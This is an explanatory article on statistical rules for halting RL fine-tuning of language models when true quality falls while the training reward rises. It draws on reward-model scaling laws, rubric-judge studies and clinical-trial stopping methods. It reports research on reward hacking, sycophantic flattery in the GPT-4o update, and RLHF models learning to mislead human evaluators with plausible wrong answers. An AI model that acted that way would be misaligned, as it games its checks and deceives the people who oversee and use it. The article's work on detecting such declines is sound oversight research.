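# Interim monitoring rules for halting RL fine-tuning when true performance may be falling

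## How true performance can fall while the training reward rises

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. The model answers a large set of prompts, a grader scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. This cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

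Training optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for true performance. True performance is the quality the developers want, which they can measure only slowly and at some expense. The proxy reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In newer systems it may come from a language model that marks answers against a list of criteria. Early in a run, the proxy reward and true performance tend to rise together. Later, in many runs, true performance begins to fall while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

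Interim monitoring can catch a fall in true performance before the run ends. At a few planned steps, people judge the current checkpoint's answers, and the developers halt training if the evidence of a decline is strong enough under a rule they wrote beforehand. Clinical trials have long used similar rules to stop early when a treatment does harm or is unlikely to help.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model has become better at earning the reward, but the reward is an imperfect measure of true performance. Its scores can therefore stay high even on held-out prompts graded by the same grader, which are the usual safeguard against overfitting. As an example of what over-optimisation can lead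 to, Lambert cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the chatbot warmly endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce such behaviour.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring a fall in true performance requires judging many answers from many checkpoints, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model was inexpensive to run, they could track the "true" score throughout optimisation.

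They plotted it against KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far training has moved the model from where it began. For each answer the trained model writes, we can compute the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. KL distance is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. At a distance of 10, the trained model's answers are typically about 22,000 times more likely under the trained model than under the starting model.

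KL distance behaves like a squared length, so the formula uses its square root, d. For RL the gain in gold score over the starting model followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

with constants a and b for each proxy. The first term is the early gain and the second bends the curve over. Across proxy sizes a stayed about the same, while b shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. Larger reward models therefore gave a later and higher peak, but still a peak.

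For the gold score to fall rather than level off, the proxy must fail on answers unlike the ones it learned from. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and RL then pushes answers to lengths at which this is no longer true. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds that the proxy's accuracy among the best responses determines the outcome, because optimisation moves the model towards those responses. Average accuracy can be high even when the proxy fails on them. Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking high scorers then means picking partly for noise, but the expected true gain is still a fixed fraction of the proxy gain (the variance of the true score divided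 by the total variance), so it rises as the proxy score rises.

### Where the turning point lies

The position of the peak follows from the formula. The slope of R is a − b ln d − b, which reaches zero where ln d = a/b − 1. Hence

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gain at the peak is b times d*. Now write x for the current distance as a multiple of d*. Substitute x·d* for d, divide by the peak gain, and both constants drop out:

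share of the peak gain that remains = x(1 − ln x).

One curve thus describes every run that obeys the formula, whatever its reward model. Without a KL penalty (a term in the objective that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point), Gao and colleagues found that KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run reaches x = 2 after about twice as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

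In this example, a run of 10,000 steps has five looks (interim evaluations at which the developers may continue or halt), and true performance peaks at step 4,000. The table shows the gain in true performance at each look as a share of the peak gain (own calculation). The last column uses the quadratic curve d(a − b d) instead, for which the share is x(2 − x).

| Look at step | x | Share left, x(1 − ln x) | Share left, x(2 − x) |
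|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 6,000 | 1.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 8,000 | 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 21% | −125% |

On the first curve, true performance falls slowly at first and then faster. Two thousand steps past the peak, the model has lost about a tenth of its gain, and it has lost all of it by x = 2.72, just after the run would have finished. Human evaluators report preferences, so these losses must be converted into win rates before anyone can test for them.

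The quadratic is in the table because the data do not clearly rule it out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Quality again rose and then fell. The formula from the gold-model experiment fitted this pattern well, and a quadratic in d fitted it about equally well. The two curves nearly agree up to the peak but diverge after it, where a monitoring plan needs them. At step 8,000, the model keeps most of its gain under the gold-model formula but none under the quadratic.

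The time reading is uncertain for other reasons too. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of a run, which makes the 85% at the first look less reliable than the later figures. A strong KL penalty makes the KL distance level off, so further steps no longer increase it. In the gold-model experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings. Changing the learning rate partway through a run would also change how distance relates to steps.

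The peak is also hard to forecast from the formula because its position depends exponentially on a/b. If that ratio is 3, the peak lies at d = 7.4; if it is 3.3, the peak lies at 10.0, which is 35% later in the run (own calculation). A developer who had estimated the constants to within 10% would still not know when to stop. The experiment used a gold model, so it could not show the further decline that can arise when the labels themselves fail to capture what people want.

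### Measurements with automatic graders

In much recent RL on open-ended tasks, an LLM judge, a language model that replaces a human grader, scores outputs against a rubric of criteria for each prompt. True performance rises and then falls here too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions against a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on separate benchmarks. The stronger judge costs twenty times as much, so it is affordable for periodic checks but hardly for every training step.

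In science, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit. The medical decline was milder, from a peak of 31.2% near step 240 to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score on the same benchmark climbed to 72%. Noise may explain some of the medical decline, because the peak is the highest of about thirty noisy readings and is therefore biased upward, and two runs of one 4-billion-parameter configuration ended up 3.1 points apart, as much as the whole decline. However, a dip of three to five points appeared at all three model sizes. Yang and colleagues proposed hiding a random part of the rubric at each step, which reduced the science decline from 21.5 points to 16.4 at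 best.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that allows a rough check on the curves in the table. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. At 2.25 times the peak step, the logarithmic formula predicts a loss of 57% of the gain, and the quadratic formula predicts a loss of more than all of it (own calculation). The actual decline was smaller than both, but this does not refute the formulas, because it is a single run with a different algorithm and nobody has shown that its KL distance grew with the square of the steps, as the calculation assumes. It does suggest using the table to design a plan rather than to forecast, and trying slower declines as well. In all four main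 runs, the training grader's own score was highest at or just before the final checkpoint, so it never gave a reason to stop.

A better grader may not solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues switched to a stronger one, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of the run. They then had the panel compare the final medical model with the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it wasn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid. Whether performance fell in this run depends on whether the comparison with the rubric or the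 one without it is the right measure.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well it works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasons before its verdict and one that answers immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the immediate-answer judges produced the better writer. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. These results rely on a reference model that was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them 79% of the time, so they measure quality only by that model's standard.

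The timing varies widely, even between near-identical set-ups. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in an LLM judge. The judge gave a bonus for one chosen quirk, such as particular words, a rigid format or self-praise, and the researchers tracked the score with and without the bonus. They dated the onset of exploitation to when the gap between the two scores had opened and the quirk had become common, which need not be when true performance peaks. On an instruction-following task, onset came at step 116 for the word bonus, step 301 for the format bonus and step 478 for the self-praise bonus. Across both tasks in the study, it ranged from step 68 to step 478. Onset came sooner for quirks that already tended to accompany good answers early in training. The damage to true performance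 varied too. On the medical task, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without any bonus raised it to 47.4. Another run ended at 43.2, above its starting score but well below what training without the bonus would have achieved.

No exploitation appeared in two of the eight settings. Lambert's claim that over-optimisation is unavoidable in RL from human feedback may be right if training continues forever, but it is too strong for runs of the length people carry out in practice. If a monitoring rule is built on the assumption that true performance will fall, it will stop healthy runs.

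*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the useful KL distance that grows with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model. Doubling the comparisons raises the limit by 0.69 regardless of the starting number, so doubling the limit requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but those experiments selected among sampled answers or reweighted them and did not include RL runs. The result also gives an upper bound on the gain, not the step at which true performance will start to fall in a particular run.

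Another response is to collect fresh preferences on the model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue training. If the constants stay the same from round to round, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies that k rounds move the peak k times further out (own calculation). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this practice over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but had not vanished after the fourth, and the gains flattened after the third. Starting each round from the original model worked best. When training instead continued from the latest model, the model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a retrained reward model. A missed decline can therefore do lasting damage as well as waste training steps.

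### What carries over from clinical trials, and what does not

In an interim analysis of a trial comparing a new drug with a placebo, investigators examine the results while the trial is still running, under stopping rules they fixed in advance. They need such rules because early results fluctuate, and anyone who watches them long enough will see a stretch that looks alarming.

Monitoring can go wrong in two ways. A false halt, or false alarm, occurs when the data look bad by chance and investigators stop a run whose true performance has not fallen. A missed decline occurs when they continue a run whose true performance has fallen. Power is the probability that a monitoring plan catches a decline of a given size. It is meaningful only when that size is stated, because large declines are easy to catch and small ones are not.

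The z-score puts results on a common scale by dividing the observed difference by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. Suppose evaluators compare a later checkpoint with an earlier one on 400 prompts and prefer the later one 180 times, or 45%. If the two were equally good, the expected share would be 50%. With 400 verdicts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a shortfall of 5 points has a z-score of −2. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a z-score of −2 or lower about 2% of the time.

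A halting rule can miss a real decline. Suppose the later checkpoint's true rate is 45% and the rule calls for a halt at a score of −2 or below, which corresponds to an observed rate of 45% or below. The observed rate is about as likely to land above 45% as below it, so the rule catches the decline only about half the time. With 1,600 verdicts, it would catch the decline about 98% of the time. Each further look is also another opportunity for a low score to occur by chance, so a plan has to limit false halts over the whole run and not only at each look.

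The analogy with clinical trials breaks down here because a trial tests the same drug from start to finish. Each new patient adds data to a single estimate of the drug's effect, which becomes steadily more precise. The classical stopping boundaries rely on this accumulation.

In an RL run, the treatment changes between looks. The checkpoint at step 8,000 is a different model from the one at step 4,000, so verdicts on one are only indirect evidence about the other. Further training can also switch from helping to harming, as it does after step 4,000 in the worked example. If the results of all five looks are pooled, with equal numbers of verdicts at each, the average gain under the logarithmic formula is 71% of the peak (own calculation), whereas the model at step 10,000 has kept 21%. Discarding the earlier verdicts avoids that error, but then each look needs enough verdicts of its own to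 give a precise estimate. One advantage developers have over trialists is that they can generate new answers from a saved checkpoint whenever they want to judge it again.

The choice of control group, which a trial settles once, is also difficult here. Comparing against the model before RL, the natural counterpart of a placebo, can miss a decline. On the logarithmic curve, this comparison shows a gain at all five looks, although nearly four fifths of the peak gain has gone by the last.

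## Choosing the measure, the comparison checkpoint and the tolerated loss

A monitoring plan sets the rules in writing before a run starts. It specifies the prompts, the question evaluators answer about each one, the earlier checkpoint that serves as the control, and the largest loss the developers will accept. Buying more labels later does not make up for a poor choice of any of these.

### Prompts and measures

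The prompts should resemble the work the finished model will do, and none of them should appear in training. Developers can set aside one large pool beforehand and draw a fresh sample from it at each look, but the pool itself should stay the same throughout the run. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual ways of limiting errors over a long series of tests assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution. A developer can guarantee this by keeping the pool fixed, whereas a hospital cannot guarantee it for its patients. Both checkpoints should answer the same prompts, so that an unusually hard batch affects both.

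Two natural candidates for the main measure are blinded pairwise comparison and graded correctness. In a blinded pairwise comparison, an evaluator reads two answers to the same prompt, in random order and without knowing which checkpoint wrote which, and picks the better one. This gives a win rate, with ties counted as half a win, and works for almost any task. With graded correctness, each answer is marked right or wrong, either by an evaluator or against an answer key. This suits mathematics, code and factual questions. Style is less likely to distort the result than in a pairwise comparison, but graded correctness measures only whether an answer is right.

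Graded correctness can also require far fewer labels. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that if two models give the same answer, their scores are equal whatever the right answer is, so only the disagreements need labels. In replays of updates to classifiers, this cut the median number of labels needed for a verdict from 2,906 to 327. The guarantees don't cover preference judgements, because an evaluator can prefer one of two essays that reach the same conclusion.

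Most open-ended fine-tuning will need preferences as the main measure, and the instructions given to evaluators can strongly affect those preferences. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the panel's preference depended on whether it had the rubric. The plan should therefore state in advance what evaluators will be given.

It should also name a single primary measure. If developers test ten independent measures of a healthy run, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (own calculation). The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) expects one primary question in most trials and treats safety as a separate objective with its own acceptable increase in risk. The equivalent for RL fine-tuning is a short list of harm measures for failures that may not lower average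 preference, and may even raise it, such as invented facts, dangerous advice, or the flattery seen in the GPT-4o update. Developers can also track other measures, such as answer length, without using them to halt a run.

### Three comparison checkpoints

In the worked example, true performance follows the logarithmic curve and peaks at step 4,000. Suppose evaluators prefer the step-4,000 checkpoint to the starting model 70% of the time.

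The other win rates can be calculated by assuming that gains add on the log-odds scale, so that the log-odds of one checkpoint beating another equal the difference between their gains. The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 0.85 at 70%. At step 8,000 the model keeps 61% of the peak gain, so its log-odds against the start are 0.61 × 0.85 = 0.52, a win rate of 63%. Its log-odds against step 4,000 are 0.52 − 0.85 = −0.33, a win rate of 42%. The table gives the win rate at each look against three possible comparison checkpoints (own calculation).

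| Look at step | Against the starting model | Against the previous look | Against the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 4,000 | 70% | 53% | 53% |
| 6,000 | 68% | 48% | 48% |
| 8,000 | 63% | 44% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 42% | 34% |

The run beats the starting model at every look, so a halting rule based on that comparison would not stop it. A developer might notice the score fall from 70% to 63%, but each score has its own sampling error. With 400 verdicts for each score, the expected z-score of the drop is −2.2, whereas 400 verdicts comparing step 8,000 directly with step 4,000 give an expected z-score of −3.2 (own calculation).

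*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports the same weakness in simulations of rules for approving successive updates to diagnostic software. In one scenario, the proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of recovery. The rule that compared each update only with the first approved model did worst. It performed much like a rule that approved everything, because nearly every update was better than the first model.

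The checkpoint from the previous look is a better comparison, but it shows only the change over the latest stretch of training, so each loss appears smaller the more often developers look. With a look every 500 steps, every checkpoint in the example would win at least 47.6% of comparisons with the one before it, although the last wins only 34% against the peak (own calculation). Once the decline is under way, the gap is largest against the best checkpoint so far, and that checkpoint is the natural choice for a harm boundary, the strength of evidence at which the plan calls for a halt.

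Adding on the log-odds scale assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies Elo ratings and most reward models. This assumption can fail, because evaluators may prefer B to A and C to B and yet prefer A to C if different qualities stand out in each pair. A loss concentrated on a few prompts also changes the win rate less than the same average loss spread over all of them. The shape of the curve matters at least as much. On the quadratic curve, step 8,000 would only tie with the start and win 30% against step 4,000. If the gain fell as slowly as it did in the run by Mahmoud and colleagues, step 9,000 would still win 45% against the peak. A plan that works only for the table's figures is therefore too fragile to use.

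### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Developers have only noisy scores to tell them which checkpoint is best, and the highest score tends to overstate that checkpoint's true performance. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true win rate of 70% against the starting model, and evaluators give 400 verdicts on each. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest of the five will average 72.7% (own calculation). A sixth checkpoint of the same quality will average 70%, so it will appear to have lost almost 3 points. A rule that compares new scores with the highest earlier score will therefore halt runs whose performance has not fallen.

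The bias can also have the opposite effect if developers set the tolerated loss as a share of the best checkpoint's gain, because overestimating the gain then makes the tolerated loss too large. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, saw this in simulated series of drug trials in which the first drug always had the same true effect. In one setting, 19 of 1,000 series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. The first drug's estimated benefit (on the log-hazard scale) averaged 0.66 in those series and 0.55 in the rest.

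Fresh head-to-head labels remove the bias. After choosing a comparison checkpoint, developers generate new answers from it and the current checkpoint on new prompts, and evaluators compare the answers directly. Luck in the original prompts, answers and verdicts raised the old score, but it does not affect the new comparison, so two equally good checkpoints will split the verdicts evenly on average. Relabelling the old answers would remove less of the bias, because answers that were good by luck would still be in the comparison.

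Even with fresh labels, the developers may have picked the wrong checkpoint. The true win rates at the first three looks are 67%, 70% and 68%, and 400 verdicts cannot reliably rank them. A wrong choice would weaken the evidence of a decline only modestly, because step 8,000's true win rate would still be below 50%. It wins 45% against step 2,000 and 44% against step 6,000, compared with 42% against the true peak (own calculation).

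The same bias is more dangerous when developers search for a checkpoint to release. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the tolerated loss allowed. When each was tested at a 5% error rate and any that passed could be released, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on one set of data and testing it once on another set also kept the error rate near its target, and lets developers search the first set as freely as they like.

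### Setting the margin

A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo, so a new drug that is worse by that much has no effect. M2 is the largest loss that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M1. The FDA used these margins to assess reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the standard drug lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA took 2.1 points as M1 and decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points, and reteplase met this standard.

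In the example, M1 is the loss of everything the model gained by step 4,000, which would mean a win rate of 30% against that checkpoint. Keeping half the gain would put the limit at 40%, and step 8,000 would pass with 42%. The FDA's more cautious method starts from the lower confidence limit of the gain. With the 70% based on 400 verdicts, this method raises the limit to 42%, almost exactly step 8,000's win rate (own calculation). Keeping half is a convention from cardiology, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a chatbot. In its draft, the European Medicines Agency warns against this kind of borrowing. A drug's large effect does not justify tolerating a large loss, and the margin must be based on what the loss would mean to patients.

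The example uses a margin of 45% against the comparison checkpoint. At that limit, users would prefer that checkpoint's answer on 55 prompts out of 100, and the run would have lost about a quarter of its peak gain. Step 6,000 is within the margin, but steps 8,000 and 10,000 are beyond it.

Developers are usually tempted to choose a wider margin because of budget, since a narrow margin takes many more labels to test. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, notes that investigators may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. The European draft tells sponsors who cannot afford to rule out a meaningful loss to say so, instead of inventing a margin that fits their budget. It also rejects wider margins justified by benefits that a treatment is only expected to have. A developer who hopes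 that further training will improve coding should test coding, and should not widen the margin on general quality.

Careless evaluation makes any margin easier to meet. It tends to make an ordinary trial fail by hiding a real benefit, but in a non-inferiority trial, as the FDA explains, it can produce a false success by shrinking the measured difference between the treatments. If half the evaluators' verdicts on step 8,000 were coin flips, its expected win rate would rise from 42% to 46%, which is inside the margin (own calculation).

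Trialists can check for this by adding a placebo group. The European Medicines Agency calls this three-arm design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, because some patients go without a treatment known to work. Developers don't have this ethical problem, so at each look they can include a small batch comparing step 4,000 with the starting model. The starting model is a poor comparison for detecting a decline, but it is useful for checking the evaluators. Neither model changes between looks, so if evaluators once preferred step 4,000 on 70% of prompts and now prefer it on 55%, and the drop is too large to be chance, something has gone wrong with the evaluation.

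### How tolerated losses add up

If each checkpoint that stays within the margin becomes the comparison checkpoint for the next, losses can add up without any of them breaking the rule. Four successive checkpoints, each with a win rate of exactly 45% against the one before, would lower the win rate against the starting model from 70% to 51% (own calculation). This is known in the trial literature as bio-creep. Drug B is approved though slightly worse than drug A, then drug C though slightly worse than drug B, and eventually a drug that does nothing gets approved.

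In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, the creep appeared consistently under a rule that compared each update with the last approved one. The rule used a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. No update broke the rule, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. By the end, the approved model was significantly worse than the original on both.

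How often this happens in practice is less certain. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of eleven trials and found bio-creep rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In their worst such case, an ineffective drug was approved in 6% of series. In their last study, the average quality of new drugs depended on the current standard drug, so a worse standard led to worse successors. The share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs also fell steadily. In one setting, ineffective drugs were approved in 23% of series, compared with none when the quality of new drugs did not depend on the standard. RL checkpoints have this dependence because each one is trained from the one before, so the low rates in the constant-effect simulations are weak evidence that bio-creep would be rare in RL.

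Even if every verdict is correct, successive updates can greatly reduce the model's performance, because each one can pass with a real loss smaller than the margin. Balachandran divides one error budget among a whole series of updates and concludes that this rules out bio-creep, but it rules out only the creep caused by false verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues list two remedies that do address it. The first is to compare every checkpoint with a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress*, on drugs that prevent migraine, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. The second is a cumulative allowance. In the example, a margin of 45% gives an allowance of 0.20 on the log-odds scale. The fall from step 4,000 to step 6,000 uses 0.09 of it, and the fall from step 6,000 to step 8,000 is 0.24, which exceeds the remaining 0.11 (own calculation).

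The fixed reference is usually better for RL because it requires only one noisy comparison, whereas a cumulative total adds up the errors of several. This comparison is always possible because the reference is a saved checkpoint. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, which concerns how long a treatment should last, avoids creep by testing all durations in the same trial. Developers can likewise have evaluators judge all saved checkpoints together.

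A reference that never moves brings back the first problem, because comparison with the starting model hides the decline. Feng and colleagues address this with an approval rule that keeps a separate benchmark model and replaces it only with one that has proved superior. A checkpoint that is merely not much worse can continue training but cannot become the benchmark. Apart from occasional errors, the benchmark then only improves, but it moves slowly. Step 4,000 wins only 53% of comparisons against step 2,000, so 400 verdicts will usually fail to show that it is better. The benchmark would then often stay at step 2,000, which makes the later decline somewhat harder to see.

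### Losses hidden in an average

Even with a good comparison checkpoint, one overall win rate can hide a serious loss. If a model wins 55% of comparisons in seven of eight equally common groups of tasks and 25% in the eighth, its overall win rate is 51%, but it is much worse than the checkpoint for someone who uses it only for the eighth group.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by dividing the evaluation into groups of tasks, which they call slices, before anyone sees the results. Each slice has its own tolerance. Their procedure tests each slice at a 5% error rate and approves an updated model only if every test rules out a loss beyond that slice's tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the old model. The tests do not have to become stricter as the number of slices grows. A model with too large a loss on one slice can be approved only if the test on that slice is wrong, and the chance of that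 is at most 5% however many other slices there are. But a good model also has to pass every test. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 32 independent tests, it passes them all only 19% of the time (own calculation).

They compared this procedure with a similar-sounding alternative that approves a model unless some slice shows a statistically significant loss beyond its tolerance. In the simulation, each slice had 512 examples. Of the 32 slices, 31 had improved and one had fallen by 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.020. The alternative approved the model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the original procedure. The alternative is easier to pass with less data. It is also easier to pass with more slices, because each slice then needs stronger evidence to block approval. The 99.7% is extreme because the loss was so close to the tolerance. If that slice had fallen by 0.06, three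 times the tolerance, the alternative would have approved the model only about 5% of the time (own calculation).

A harm boundary is a rule of the second kind, because it lets training continue unless there is strong evidence of a decline. This is defensible during a run, when the model has not been released and earlier checkpoints are saved, but it is a poor basis for choosing which checkpoint to release. Suppose a checkpoint wins 46% of 400 comparisons, which gives a plausible range of roughly 42% to 50% for its true win rate. If the lowest acceptable win rate is 45%, the result neither demonstrates an unacceptable loss nor rules one out, so training can continue but the checkpoint has not been shown to be good enough to release.

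There is still little evidence that slice-by-slice approval is practical. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples per digit, and the procedure rejected every proposed update. In a second experiment, further training raised average accuracy, but the procedure also rejected the updates proposed from it. They did not test language models. With human preferences and a 45% margin, a slice on which the two checkpoints are equally good needs about 860 verdicts for a 90% chance of passing (own calculation). Developers could pay for that many verdicts per slice on three or four broad slices, once, for the checkpoint they intend to release, but few could do so for 32 slices at every look.

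## When human evaluators themselves miss the decline

A win rate measures true performance only if evaluators tend to prefer the better answer. Careless evaluators pull the win rate towards 50%, but the error is more serious if training makes bad answers more convincing. The evaluators' mistakes then favour the later checkpoint, and collecting more labels doesn't help, because the new labels have the same bias.

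In the worked example, a small bias would hide the decline. Step 8,000 should win 42% of comparisons with step 4,000, which is below the 45% margin. Suppose its answers have also become persuasive enough to win 53% of comparisons with equally good answers from step 4,000. If this advantage adds on the log-odds scale, the observed win rate is 45%, at the edge of the margin. If its answers won 58% of comparisons with equally good answers, the two checkpoints would look equally good (own calculation).

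### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RL from human feedback has this effect on real evaluators. They used two datasets with known answers. QuALITY has questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. APPS has programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the dataset's tests.

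The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models. For QuALITY, they tried both a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate people's evaluations of such arguments, and a general one, trained on chatbot users' preferences. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, with the passage in front of them. Reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes at a normal pace (own calculation), so they could only skim it. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. For each dataset, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RL, without knowing which version had written them. They were paid more for correct verdicts.

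Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely improved. The last column of the table gives the false-approval rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
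| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval rates on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the rise in those rates. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the QuALITY evaluators and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain it either. With only ten programmers, though, that result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

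After RL, the QuALITY model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One passed four such tests but only 27% of the APPS tests. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness rose and false approvals increased much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

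### A dispute about the cause

The published re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's training code. The code cut the QuALITY stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It left the story out of the reward model's input entirely. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not penalise it for wrong answers. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

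Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward increased. The original result therefore depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either.

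The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It does much less to weaken the finding that matters for monitoring, which is that evaluators who had the passages and worked under reasonable conditions still approved more wrong answers after RL than before. A monitoring plan should also catch faults like an input cut short by mistake. A developer with this bug who relied on approval would have seen an improvement of 6 to 9 points on QuALITY and continued the run.

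In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found a similar gap with real people. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from customers. The first learned from ratings that simulated customers gave immediately after the conversation, and the second from ratings they gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. In a study with 200 participants, the two versions received almost equal immediate ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first version's true usefulness was −0.16 and the second's was 0.43. A comparison based on immediate satisfaction would have missed this difference. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, which the researchers had designed so that customers could not check what the assistant told them.

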